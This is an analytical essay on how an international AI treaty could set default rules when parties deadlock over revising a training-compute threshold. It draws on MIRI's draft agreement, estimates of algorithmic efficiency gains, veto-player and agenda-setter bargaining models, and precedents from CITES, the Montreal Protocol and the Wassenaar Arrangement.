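# Default rules when treaty parties cannot agree on revising a compute threshold

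## What a compute threshold limits and why a fixed number does not stand still

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a legal rule applies to the training of an AI system. Some proposals for an international agreement on advanced AI would bar states from carrying out, or permitting on their territory, any training above such a threshold. The treaty's drafters have to choose the number and decide how the parties can change it, because AI methods improve quickly and a number that suits one year may not suit the next. Some parties may later want a lower number and others a higher one, with too little support for either. The treaty then needs a rule for what the threshold is while the disagreement lasts.

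### Why the limit falls on computation

Today's AI systems are neural networks, which consist of a very large set of numerical weights. A training run adjusts those weights step by step until the network performs well on its training data. Engineers measure the size of a run by the total number of arithmetic steps it takes, which they call floating-point operations, or FLOP. The total does not depend on how long the run took. A thousand chips working for one day perform as many FLOP as ten of the same chips working for a hundred days.

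Supporters of a treaty worry about what AI systems can do, and FLOP are only a stand-in for that capability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe, gives the reason for using a stand-in in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Developers learn what a system can do only after they have trained it, and by then a dangerous system already exists. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that a state could hardly prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of such a system, and that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

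Computation is easier to police than capability. A developer can estimate the FLOP of a run before starting it, inspectors can check the total from outside by monitoring the chips, and few actors can reach large totals because they cost a lot of money. MIRI concedes that the link between computation and capability is loose. With better data or algorithms, a small run can produce a stronger model than a large one, and experts still disagree about which operations to count. Capability also depends heavily on how developers refine a model after the main training and how long they let it work on each answer.

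### The numbers in MIRI's draft

The most detailed example is MIRI's draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, published in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP (the ban threshold). Anyone planning a run between 10^22 FLOP (the monitoring threshold) and 10^24 FLOP must declare it, obtain approval in advance and accept supervision. Smaller runs are unrestricted.

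The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. As a deliberate precaution, the ban's threshold is somewhat below the training compute of models that were near the frontier in 2025. People could keep using models that predate the agreement, including those above the threshold, and could train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP.

The draft also limits chips. Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. MIRI calculates that a cluster of this size would need 730 days to perform the 10^24 FLOP that would break the ban, which implies about 10^15 operations per second for each chip. At that speed it would reach the monitoring threshold in just over a week, so an unmonitored cluster could easily carry out small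 runs. MIRI hopes that somebody would notice a two-year run, but admits that inspectors probably could not reliably detect clusters this small.

Compute thresholds in treaties remain a proposal, and no binding treaty appears to contain one as of December 2026. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, has none. Ordinary legislation does use them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Exceeding that threshold triggers duties for the developer but is not prohibited.

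If states concluded a treaty with a threshold, they would probably put the number in an annex. Amending the main text of a treaty normally requires ratification by national governments or parliaments, which can take years. Many treaties therefore put technical lists and values in annexes, which the conference of the parties, the regular meeting of all member states, can revise by a simpler procedure. CITES, the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, lists its protected species in appendices, which two thirds of the parties present and voting can change. The MIRI draft also allows changes to its thresholds after the agreement takes effect. A simpler procedure makes a decision more likely but does not guarantee that the parties will reach one.

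### Effective drift

Suppose the parties cannot agree and the ban stays at 10^24 FLOP. A year later, developers have better algorithms and cleaner data, so 10^24 FLOP produce a more capable model. Effective drift is this change in what a fixed threshold permits. If a given capability needs *g* times less computation each year, then a run of *C* FLOP after *t* years produces a model as capable as a run of *C* × *g*^*t* FLOP would have produced at the start.

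*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement in computation per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year. Cheaper chips bring 10^24 FLOP within reach of more developers but do not change what 10^24 FLOP can produce, so they would weaken a threshold set in dollars but not one set in FLOP. Better methods do change what 10^24 FLOP can produce, and they also make inspection harder. At a threefold gain each year, according to the same paper's calculation, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Inspectors who want to detect the same capability therefore have to watch ever smaller clusters.

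### How fast methods improve

The threefold figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who studied language models from 2012 to 2023. They focused on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. They found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a 2.83-fold reduction a year, or a factor of 22,000 over the whole period. This was the standard estimate for some time, and the MIRI draft uses it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, compares it with two similar estimates, a guess of fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a figure of about threefold that researchers derived from the falling prices of open models. But the 2024 study's data end in 2023, before developers began using large amounts of computation in the later stages of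 training.

Newer work has revised the estimate both up and down. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They removed the period's main innovations from small models to measure how much efficiency each had contributed, and together these explained less than a factor of ten. From the literature, they estimated that innovations they had not tested added less than another factor of ten. They argue that much of the remainder comes from methods that improve efficiency more in larger runs, and the computation in notable runs was growing about 4.1-fold a year at the time. If they are right, the historical rate partly reflects growth in scale, which a ban on larger runs would stop, so drift under a treaty could be slower than the record suggests. A follow-up, *Measuring the Dark Energy of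 AI Progress*, puts the gain with data and model size held fixed at only about 1.6-fold a year.

Holding the data fixed, however, leaves out much of the gain in efficiency. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models that paired each year's model design with each year's public dataset from 2019 to 2025. Better data had improved efficiency 12-fold over the period and better designs 3.7-fold, for a combined gain of about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of MIRI's ban threshold, and they warn that data quality may matter less for big models.

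The higher estimates come from comparing finished models on tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. They then related the capability *C* of a model to its training computation *F* by the formula

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *k* is the return on additional computation and *b* the quality of the methods. To estimate *k* they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because within a family only the scale changes and the recipe stays the same. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. For *C* to stay constant while *b* rises, *F* has to fall by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168) each year, which is about six. The uncertainty is very large, from 1 (no gain at all) to 50, mainly because the three families give different values of *k*.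 If one follows the models with the best methods at each date, in place of the most capable ones, the central figure becomes about nine.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates catch-up progress at 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. It fits a trend to the models that reached some level of capability with less training computation than any earlier model, and it counts gains from post-training, the refinement that follows pretraining. This measures how much less computation a latecomer needs each year to reach a level that somebody else has already reached. That is arguably the more relevant quantity for MIRI's treaty, since the ban would hold everyone below a frontier that already exists. Latecomers can also train on the output of stronger models, which is called distillation. Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models from their data, but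 a treaty that leaves the old models in use would still allow distillation unless its other rules prevented it.

The table applies each yearly rate to a ban that stays at 10^24 FLOP for five years.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain | What 10^24 FLOP is worth after five years, in FLOP at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* | Algorithms only, with data and model size fixed | 1.6-fold | 1.0 × 10^25 |
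| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Benchmark capability, most capable models | about 6-fold | 7.8 × 10^27 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Benchmark capability, best methods at each date | about 9-fold | 5.9 × 10^28 |
| MIRI (2025) | Catching up with a known level, post-training included | 16- to 60-fold | 10^30 to 7.8 × 10^32 |

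The last row extends a trend from about two years of data over five years, and gains that large would probably run out sooner, so it is not a forecast. The table does show how much a treaty's prospects depend on the yearly rate, which researchers cannot yet estimate precisely, because a modest difference in that rate becomes an enormous one after five years.

### The 2026 data on pretraining loss

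In November 2026, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) published OpenAI's internal record of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss, and lower is better. Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) analysed the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

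The figure of seven does not belong in the formula for drift. The estimates in the table measure how much less computation a given result needs, whereas the loss record tracks OpenAI's successive models regardless of how much computation they used. Larger runs and better methods both lower the loss. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep stretch partly reflects a backlog and need not continue. It would still matter for a treaty, because a similar backlog can build up during a deadlock and make the drift happen in jumps.

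Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when OpenAI's progress came mostly from post-training. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Conversely, Techkoll reports that the early 2026 break in loss does not appear in two broad indexes of capability.

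One remedy for drift is to limit something closer to capability than FLOP. Pachocki wants AI companies to adopt common limits based partly on loss. A limit on loss would account for better pretraining methods automatically, because a more efficient run would reach the limit sooner. But Kaplan (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among reasoning models with public weights, capability at a fixed loss rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the frontier of such models, with a confidence interval from 35 to 75 percent. Nobody knows whether this carries over to the leading companies' closed models. If it does, a fixed limit on loss would also drift, with the capability it allows rising perhaps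 half as fast as capability at the frontier.

### A five-year deadlock

A simple case helps to compare treaty rules. A treaty enters into force with a ban at 10^24 FLOP, the parties fail for five years to agree on another number, and efficiency triples every year. Barnett reports a range of 3 to 60 times, and this case uses the low end, so it is unlikely to exaggerate the problem unless the treaty itself slows research.

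The ban loosens without any party voting to change it. After one year it permits what would have required 3 × 10^24 FLOP at the start, and after two years what would have required 9 × 10^24. After five years the factor is 3^5, or 243, so the same threshold permits what would have required 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

The lower limits fare worse. After five years, a developer can match the original 10^24 FLOP run with about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. That is less than half the monitoring threshold, so nobody would have to declare the run. A run of 10^22 FLOP, the threshold itself, matches the original a little after the fourth year. The cluster of 16 chips that needed 730 days for the original run could match it in three days after five years. Scher and colleagues recognise that the size of cluster inspectors must watch shrinks at the same rate as the computation needed. A threefold yearly gain reduces it from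 16 chips to one in about two and a half years. They write that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

The threshold's effect also drifts before the treaty begins. MIRI imagines its agreement taking effect one or two years after publication. At the same rate of progress, training with 10^24 FLOP on the first day would be equivalent to training with three to nine times as much compute when the drafters chose the number.

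The treaty's own rules may slow these yearly gains. The MIRI draft restricts research that would make general AI systems more capable, and inspectors would check that runs above the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP use only approved methods. If such limits held the yearly gain to 1.2-fold, five years of deadlock would multiply the effective compute of a 10^24 FLOP run by about 2.5, rather than by 243 at the threefold rate. But the limits might not work that well. Runs below the monitoring threshold escape the check on methods. Patel and Han's results suggest that restrictions on algorithms alone would miss much of the gain, although MIRI expects its draft to limit improvements in data to some extent. Enforcement also depends on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence about perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of researchers, and Barnett warns that controls on people would become much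 less effective once AI systems can do the research themselves. The threefold rate therefore applies to a treaty whose research limits are weak or absent, and a lower rate would be appropriate if the limits were more effective.

When the parties reach no decision on the threshold, the treaty's default rule sets it. A treaty that does not specify a default rule still has one, because the old number remains in force. Drafters have six main options: keep the agreed number and let willing parties adopt a lower one; lower it on a schedule unless the parties vote to stop the reductions; adopt a proposed number unless the parties reject it; let the number expire unless the parties renew it; have a technical body set an interim number; or tie the number to the largest training run to date.

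## How the result of no agreement shapes what parties will accept

A default rule matters even in a treaty whose parties usually reach agreement. Each government compares a proposed threshold with the one that will apply if the talks fail, and it has no reason to accept anything worse. The default therefore influences the thresholds that parties agree on. Political scientists, economists and lawyers worked out this logic for legislatures, school budgets and private contracts. None of that work concerns AI, but the analogy to a compute threshold is fairly close, because a threshold is a single number that some parties want higher and others lower.

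### Who can block a change

In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) defined a veto player as an individual or collective actor who must agree to a policy decision, and used the concept to compare the capacity of very different constitutions to change policy. The winset of an existing policy is the set of alternatives that would defeat it. If the winset is small, large changes are impossible. It tends to shrink as the number of veto players grows and as their aims move apart. Tsebelis uses the term "status quo" for the existing policy, but notes that "default solution" would be better, since failure to agree does not always leave things as they were.

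A treaty's decision rule determines which parties are veto players, and under consensus every party present is one. Consensus or unanimity is the usual rule, at least in environmental treaties. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz 2006) cites a database in which the two account for 47 percent of formal decision rules and 79 percent of those that parties use in practice.

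In *Veto Players* (2002), Tsebelis shows that a veto player whose aims lie among those of the others does not affect the result, because any proposal that satisfies the outer players also satisfies the inner one. If the parties' positions fall on a single scale, the result under a consensus treaty with fifty parties therefore depends only on the most cautious and the most permissive of them.

A majority rule narrows the range of defaults that parties cannot change, but does not eliminate it. Suppose nine parties need a two-thirds vote, so six must agree, and rank them from the most cautious to the most permissive. Six will vote to tighten only if the default is looser than the sixth party wants, and six will vote to loosen only if it is tighter than the fourth party wants. A default between the fourth and sixth parties' ideals therefore stays in place. *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay* (Callander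 and Martin, 2016) describes the same "gridlock interval" in the US Senate, between the positions of the 41st and 60th senators.

Hovi and Sprinz argue that a veto helps whoever prefers the default, not, as people often assume, whoever wants the weakest rules. Under CITES, the wildlife convention, lifting a ban on trade in a species takes the same two-thirds vote as imposing one. A little over a third of the votes can therefore block a ban before it is adopted and keep it in place afterwards.

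### The fallback and the power to propose

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, added the question of who makes the proposal. In their model, an official such as a school superintendent proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, the law supplies a fallback, which may be last year's budget or nothing. In *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), they call this fallback the reversion point. The superintendent wants as much money as possible and knows what each voter would accept.

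When the fallback is below what the median voter wants, the superintendent asks for the largest sum that a majority still prefers to the fallback. That sum can be far above what the median voter would have chosen, and it rises as the fallback falls, since voters who face closed schools will approve almost any budget. If the fallback meets or exceeds what the median voter wants, no larger budget can pass. Romer and Rosenthal applied this reasoning to the sunset laws then before Congress, under which programmes would lapse unless renewed. They concluded that such laws may give more power to an agency whose programme nobody wants to lose, because the alternative to its proposal is no funding.

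Oregon's school districts offered a test of the model. Their fallback budgets depended on what they had spent in 1916, and many were zero. In 1987 the state introduced a safety net that raised the fallback to at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this sharply limited proposers' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. This finding supports the model, but in a setting where a court could enforce the result, which a treaty body often cannot count on.

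### An example with two parties

Let two parties bargain over a ban threshold, and measure it by the base-10 logarithm of the FLOP, so that 24 stands for 10^24. A cautious party wants 23 and a permissive party wants 25. Each dislikes distance from its ideal equally in both directions, so a threshold ten times too high is as bad for it as one ten times too low. Both must consent to any change. If the default is *r*, a party with ideal *i* will accept a proposal *x* when

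|*x* − *i*| ≤ |*r* − *i*|,

that is, when the proposal is no further from its ideal than the default is.

A default of 24 is one unit from each party's ideal. The cautious party therefore accepts anything from 22 to 24, and the permissive party accepts anything from 24 to 26. Only 24 is in both ranges, so the threshold cannot change.

If the default is instead 22, the cautious party is still one unit from its ideal and still accepts 22 to 24. The permissive party is three units from its ideal and accepts 22 to 28. The ranges overlap from 22 to 24, but both parties prefer 23 to anything lower, so they have no reason to settle below 23. They can settle between 23 and 24.

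A default of 26 gives the mirror image. The cautious party, whose preferred threshold is three units from the default, accepts 20 to 26, and the permissive party accepts 24 to 26. Both prefer 25 to anything higher, so they would settle between 24 and 25.

A default at either party's ideal threshold is also stuck. At 23, the cautious party already has what it wants and will veto any change, and at 25 the permissive party will do the same. Every default from 23 to 25 is stuck because no change can help one party without hurting the other.

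| Default | Cautious party accepts | Permissive party accepts | Possible settlements | Result if the cautious party proposes | Result if the permissive party proposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 21 to 25 | 21 to 29 | 23 to 25 | 23 | 25 |
| 22 | 22 to 24 | 22 to 28 | 23 to 24 | 23 | 24 |
| 23 | 23 only | 23 to 27 | none | 23 | 23 |
| 24 | 22 to 24 | 24 to 26 | none | 24 | 24 |
| 25 | 21 to 25 | 25 only | none | 25 | 25 |
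| 26 | 20 to 26 | 24 to 26 | 24 to 25 | 24 | 25 |
| 27 | 19 to 27 | 23 to 27 | 23 to 25 | 23 | 25 |

The last two columns assume that one party can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and that the other accepts when indifferent. They show the treaty version of the school-budget paradox: if the permissive party makes the offer, lowering the default from 23 to 21 raises the agreed threshold from 23 to 25. The lower default is far stricter than even the cautious party wants, so that party will accept a looser threshold than it would like in order to avoid it. In this model, the safest default for cautious states is therefore their own ideal threshold rather than the strictest one, because they would reject any offer to change it.

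The right to propose matters only when there is a change the parties would accept over the default. Tsebelis makes the general point that a proposer's influence shrinks with the winset, which is the set of such changes. In the three rows of the table where the parties are stuck, the proposer has no influence. At 21 or 27, the proposer determines the outcome. In a real treaty, the proposer might be the chair of the conference, a technical body that drafts the text, or whichever party's draft comes to a vote.

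The order of voting can have a similar effect. Hovi and Sprinz show this for two parties that both prefer either of two proposals to the default. In the example, the default is 20 and both parties prefer 23 and 25 to it. If they vote on 23 first, the permissive party can safely veto it, because the cautious party will then accept 25 to avoid 20. If they vote on 25 first, the cautious party vetoes it and gets 23, because the permissive party also wants to avoid 20.

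### A frozen number with a moving effect

If the parties leave a compute threshold unchanged, its effect still changes over time, although the analysis so far has treated the default's effect as constant. *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel 2012) distinguishes the rule a legislature writes from the outcome it produces, and models the outcome as the rule plus the state of the world. Effective drift fits this form. On the logarithmic scale, a threshold frozen at *N* has, after *t* years, the effect that *N* + *t* log₁₀ *g* had at the start, where *g* is again the yearly gain in efficiency. With a threefold gain, the second term grows by about 0.48 a year.

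Suppose both parties care about what a model can do, so their ideal limits stay at 23 and 25 when measured by what compute could achieve at the start. To keep its original effect, the limit would have to fall by a factor of three every year, so keeping the number fixed loosens it. A default frozen at 24 is equivalent to 24.48 after one year and 24.95 after two. By then the cautious party, which began one unit from its ideal, is almost two units away. The permissive party has nearly everything it wanted without having won a vote, and it will veto any proposal to restore the original effect.

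The length of this phase depends on the yearly gain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts that gain at roughly two to six times a year. The frozen default takes 3.3 years to reach the permissive party's ideal at the low end of that range and 1.3 years at the high end.

In domestic politics too, the effects of a fixed rule change with its surroundings, and those who gain from the change can get their way by blocking updates, as *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker 2020) describes. A standard example is a minimum wage that nobody adjusts for inflation. In the European Community of the 1970s and 1980s, governments had set common farm prices far above world prices and could change them only by unanimous agreement. Without agreement the old policy continued, although it fitted its circumstances less well each year. *The Joint-Decision Trap* (Scharpf 1988) recounts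 that farmers produced growing surpluses and that subsidies rose from over 6 billion ECU, the Community's unit of account, in 1976 to 16.5 billion in 1984.

Drift can also end a deadlock. In the two-party example, the frozen default passes 25 after about two years and starts to displease the permissive party as well. After five years it reaches 26.39. The permissive party would then accept anything down to 23.61 in starting terms, and the parties could settle between 23.61 and 25. In that year's FLOP, this is a threshold between about 1.7 × 10^21 and 4.1 × 10^22. Even the loosest of these settlements would cut the treaty's number by a factor of 24.

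Callander and Martin distinguish change that helps one side at the other's expense, as with the minimum wage, from decay that hurts everyone. For example, when motor cars arrived, they killed so many pedestrians that all sides wanted new traffic laws, though they disagreed about which ones. In their model, shared harm breaks the deadlock, and whoever controls the proposals takes most of the benefit. Effective drift may at first help one side at the other's expense and later hurt everyone.

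The parties cannot count on developing a common interest in tightening the threshold. The permissive party's ideal may rise too, perhaps because it expects safety methods to improve. If its ideal rises as fast as efficiency, the frozen default never overtakes it and that party never wants to tighten. The common interest may also come too late. Barnett warns that governing AI through computation would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, and by then a new threshold would achieve little.

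### Defaults that copy agreement and defaults that press for it

Contract law involves a similar choice of default when a contract leaves out a term. *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (Ayres and Gertner, 1989) distinguishes two kinds of default. A majoritarian default supplies the term most parties would have chosen, which saves them the trouble of writing it. A penalty default supplies a term that at least one party will dislike, which gives the parties a reason to write their own or to disclose what they know.

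Under American sales law, a court can fill in a reasonable price if a contract omits one. If the contract omits the quantity, the court generally will not enforce it, which amounts to a default quantity of zero. Ayres and Gertner's explanation is that the parties can settle the quantity beforehand far more easily than a court can reconstruct it later. They read the English case *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854) in a similar way. A carrier who delivered a mill's broken shaft late did not owe the miller his lost profits, because the carrier could not have foreseen them. This rule gives a customer with unusually high stakes a reason to disclose them before signing.

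A majoritarian default is hard to identify for a compute threshold. At every point between 23 and 25, the two parties' distances from their ideals add up to two, so no number in that range is better for them jointly than another. Ben-Shahar (2009), in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*, makes this point about contract terms such as price, which only divide the gains between the parties. The term they would have agreed on depends on their relative strength, and he explores filling such gaps with terms that favour the stronger side. A treaty that did so would openly give the most powerful state its preferred number, which might make the default more durable but not safer.

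A penalty default lies outside the range from 23 to 25, so both parties can gain by agreeing on something else, but it leaves one party worse off than the other. A default of 22 is one unit from the cautious party's ideal and three from the permissive party's, and a default of 26 is the reverse. This two-unit difference remains however far outside the range the default is set. States will foresee this when they negotiate the treaty, and they may argue over the default instead of the threshold.

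The contract analogy also fails in one respect, because treaty parties who disagree about later revisions are already bound. Parties to a private contract can avoid a penalty default by writing the missing term before they sign, but treaty parties need each other's consent to escape it. If they misjudge each other, they suffer the penalty instead of only being threatened with it.

### What the model assumes

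Romer and Rosenthal state that they study a single vote under certainty, where the proposer knows what everyone wants. States may not know what other parties want, and they have reason to exaggerate their own positions. If the default is 26 and the cautious party proposes, it should offer 24. But if it wrongly believes that the permissive party's ideal is 24.5, it will offer 23, the lowest number it thinks that party would accept. The permissive party will refuse, and 26 will take effect, although both would have preferred anything between 24 and 25. In repeated bargaining, a party may also refuse an acceptable offer in the hope of a better one.

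The model also treats the threshold in isolation from other issues. Tsebelis excludes deals in which a player gives way in return for a promise on another issue, because they would make almost any outcome possible. Diplomats routinely make such deals. A permissive state might accept a lower threshold in exchange for access to chips. Even without such a deal, a veto can be hard to use. Hovi and Sprinz recount that Britain, isolated among European governments in the 1980s, finally accepted limits on pollution from large power plants, though it could have blocked them.

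The model's most important assumption for a treaty between major powers is that the parties stay in and obey. Scharpf explicitly limits his argument to systems that members cannot leave. If a party can withdraw, its fallback is either the default or withdrawal, whichever it prefers. Suppose the permissive party regards withdrawal as no worse than a threshold two units from its ideal. A default of 22, three units away, then puts no pressure on it, because it would withdraw first. If talks fail, the cautious party now faces the other's withdrawal instead of a threshold of 22. If it considers that withdrawal as bad as a threshold four units from its own ideal, it will accept 25 to prevent it, whereas before it would have accepted at most 24. A state that stays in the treaty but secretly trains above the limit weakens the default in much the same way, because it escapes the restriction that would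 otherwise push it to compromise.

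## The agreed number stays and willing parties may go lower

The simplest default rule keeps the last agreed number in force until the parties agree on another. MIRI's draft treaty uses this rule for its compute thresholds. Environmental treaties often also let any party apply a tighter limit at home, so cautious states can act while the common number remains unchanged.

### The case for keeping the old number

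The old number is the only one that every party has accepted. Governments negotiated it, and in many countries a parliament approved the treaty that contains it. Keeping it when the parties cannot agree means that no state takes on new obligations against its will, which matters to governments that would not join if other states could later impose new terms on them. For compute, however, the argument from consent has a weakness, because effective drift changes what the agreed number permits. It is not obvious that a government that accepted 10^24 FLOP in the first year also accepted what 10^24 FLOP can produce in the fifth.

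Inspectors also benefit from a fixed number, because other limits depend on it. If the parties cut the ban threshold to a third and still wanted an unmonitored cluster to take two years to reach it, they would have to lower the 16-chip limit on unmonitored clusters to about five, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search could become quite difficult below 100. Developers benefit too, because they must submit their code, data and a FLOP estimate before a run above the monitoring threshold, and they can plan better if the limit will not change halfway through.

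The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is a precedent for a fixed cap. It limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and Scher and colleagues cite it to show that numerical caps prevent disputes over vaguer wording. But a kiloton measures the explosion itself, so the cap meant the same thing in every later year. A fixed FLOP cap would not, because FLOP measure only what goes into a model.

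Keeping the agreed number also avoids giving any government a reason to leave over a change it never approved. The MIRI draft allows a party to withdraw, with twelve months' notice, if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A government could plausibly claim this if others imposed a much tighter limit on it, but would find the claim harder to make about a limit it had agreed to.

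The rule protects a tight limit from later pressure to relax it, because loosening the limit requires the same consensus as tightening it. Scher and colleagues count this as a strength of their draft. They compare it to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose parties have never amended it and instead adapt it through a review conference every five years.

### MIRI's consensus rule

Article III of the draft gives the main decisions to an Executive Council, which at first has only two members, the United States and China. Its decisions require consensus, and the default is explicit: "If consensus cannot be reached, the proposed changes are not adopted." Either member can also veto the decisions of the technical body, whose head may change a threshold alone only in an emergency and for only thirty days. Other parties can recommend amendments, but the Council does not have to adopt them.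 MIRI kept the Council small so that few governments would have to agree on a change, and each state that joins later adds another veto.

With two members, the Council closely resembles the two-party example, where the threshold stays at the default of 10^24 FLOP. After five years of threefold annual efficiency gains, a ban at that threshold would permit the equivalent of about 60 times the training compute of DeepSeek-R1. The draft provides for a review conference after three years, where all parties could discuss the problem, but the Council would still need consensus to act.

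Two other provisions would partly make up for the frozen number. Runs above the monitoring threshold may use only techniques on an approved list, and either Council member can veto an addition. If the members deadlock, new techniques stay out of these runs, so the draft's default is cautious here.

The second provision is in Article IV, which requires an American and a Chinese inspector to approve every run above 10^22 FLOP in writing before it starts. Either may withhold approval. A Council member that failed to get the ban lowered could tell its inspectors to refuse every request, which would in practice lower the ban to 10^22 FLOP for everyone. At a threefold yearly gain, this would offset about four years of drift. But it would stop harmless runs, and the other member could retaliate by refusing approvals too. The article sets up a check on individual runs, so using it to impose a general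 limit would strain the treaty.

### What a stricter-measures clause adds

A party that cannot get the agreed threshold lowered can still set a lower one for itself, and a stricter-measures clause confirms that it may. MIRI's articles on training, chips and revision contain no such clause, so the idea of applying one to compute thresholds comes by analogy, mainly from environmental law.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has the plainest clause allowing parties to go beyond a treaty's requirements. Article 2(11) reads, "Parties may take more stringent measures than those required by this Article" (UNEP, *Article 2*). Article XIV(1) of CITES (1973) is more detailed. It preserves parties' right to adopt "stricter domestic measures" on the trade, taking, possession or transport of listed species, up to a complete ban, and to restrict trade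 in species that the convention does not list.

Article 193 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets member states adopt stricter environmental measures than the EU's common rules if the measures are compatible with the EU treaties and the states notify the European Commission of them. An early European Community regulation on CITES had already set the first condition, allowing stricter national measures only "in compliance with the Treaty".

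A state can usually tighten its own law without a clause permitting it, because a treaty that bans training above 10^24 FLOP does not require anyone to allow training below that level. In CITES's *Interpretation of Article XIV, Paragraph 1*, France said the CITES clause recognizes each state's sovereignty over its own resources, which suggests that the clause mainly confirms a freedom states already had.

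A stricter-measures clause does remove some doubts. Article IV of the MIRI draft lets parties and entities within their jurisdiction carry out runs below the monitoring threshold without approval from the technical body. A company might read this as a right to carry them out whatever its own government decides, and the clause would defeat that argument. The CITES clause may have begun with a similar purpose. *Cooperation between Parties and Promotion of Multilateral Measures* (2007), a paper by the CITES secretariat, infers that the clause's main aim may have been to keep a country's existing stricter laws valid when it joined. Parties have used the clause widely. Among those that reported for 2003 and 2004, 75 percent had stricter rules on trade and 60 percent on taking animals or plants from the wild.

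The main benefit of a stricter-measures clause is some protection against claims under other agreements. If a state sets a lower limit on training, foreign investors, such as the owner of a data centre built for larger runs, might seek compensation under an investment treaty. The state might also refuse to import models trained abroad above its limit, or refuse to export chips to countries with a higher one. World trade law generally forbids bans on imports and exports, with exceptions for purposes such as health and security. If both countries had ratified an AI treaty with a stricter-measures clause, the state could argue that the other country had recognised such measures as legitimate.

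That argument would help but might not win the case. The Montreal clause overrides only the protocol's own control measures. The CITES clause provides only that CITES does not take the right away, and Article 193 expressly makes national measures subject to the EU treaties. The CITES secretariat reports that members of the convention's standing committee wanted stricter measures to be consistent with World Trade Organization rules. It also lists the competitiveness of local producers among the apparent motives for such measures, and a trade court would look for that motive. Drafters who want firmer protection would have to write that the AI treaty prevails over trade and investment obligations between its parties.

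The Montreal clause is also needed less than its counterpart in a frozen compute treaty would be. If the parties to the protocol cannot reach consensus on deeper cuts to a listed chemical, two thirds of those voting can adopt cuts that bind all parties, if they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. Under MIRI's consensus rule, a party that wants a lasting reduction and cannot persuade the Council can only change its own law.

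### The Wassenaar deadlock

The closest technological case is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that has coordinated export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses) since 1996. The members agree by consensus on lists of items and apply them through their own laws. If they cannot agree on a new item, the list stays as it was, but each member may still control the item on its own. The arrangement is not a treaty, but it has both parts of the rule.

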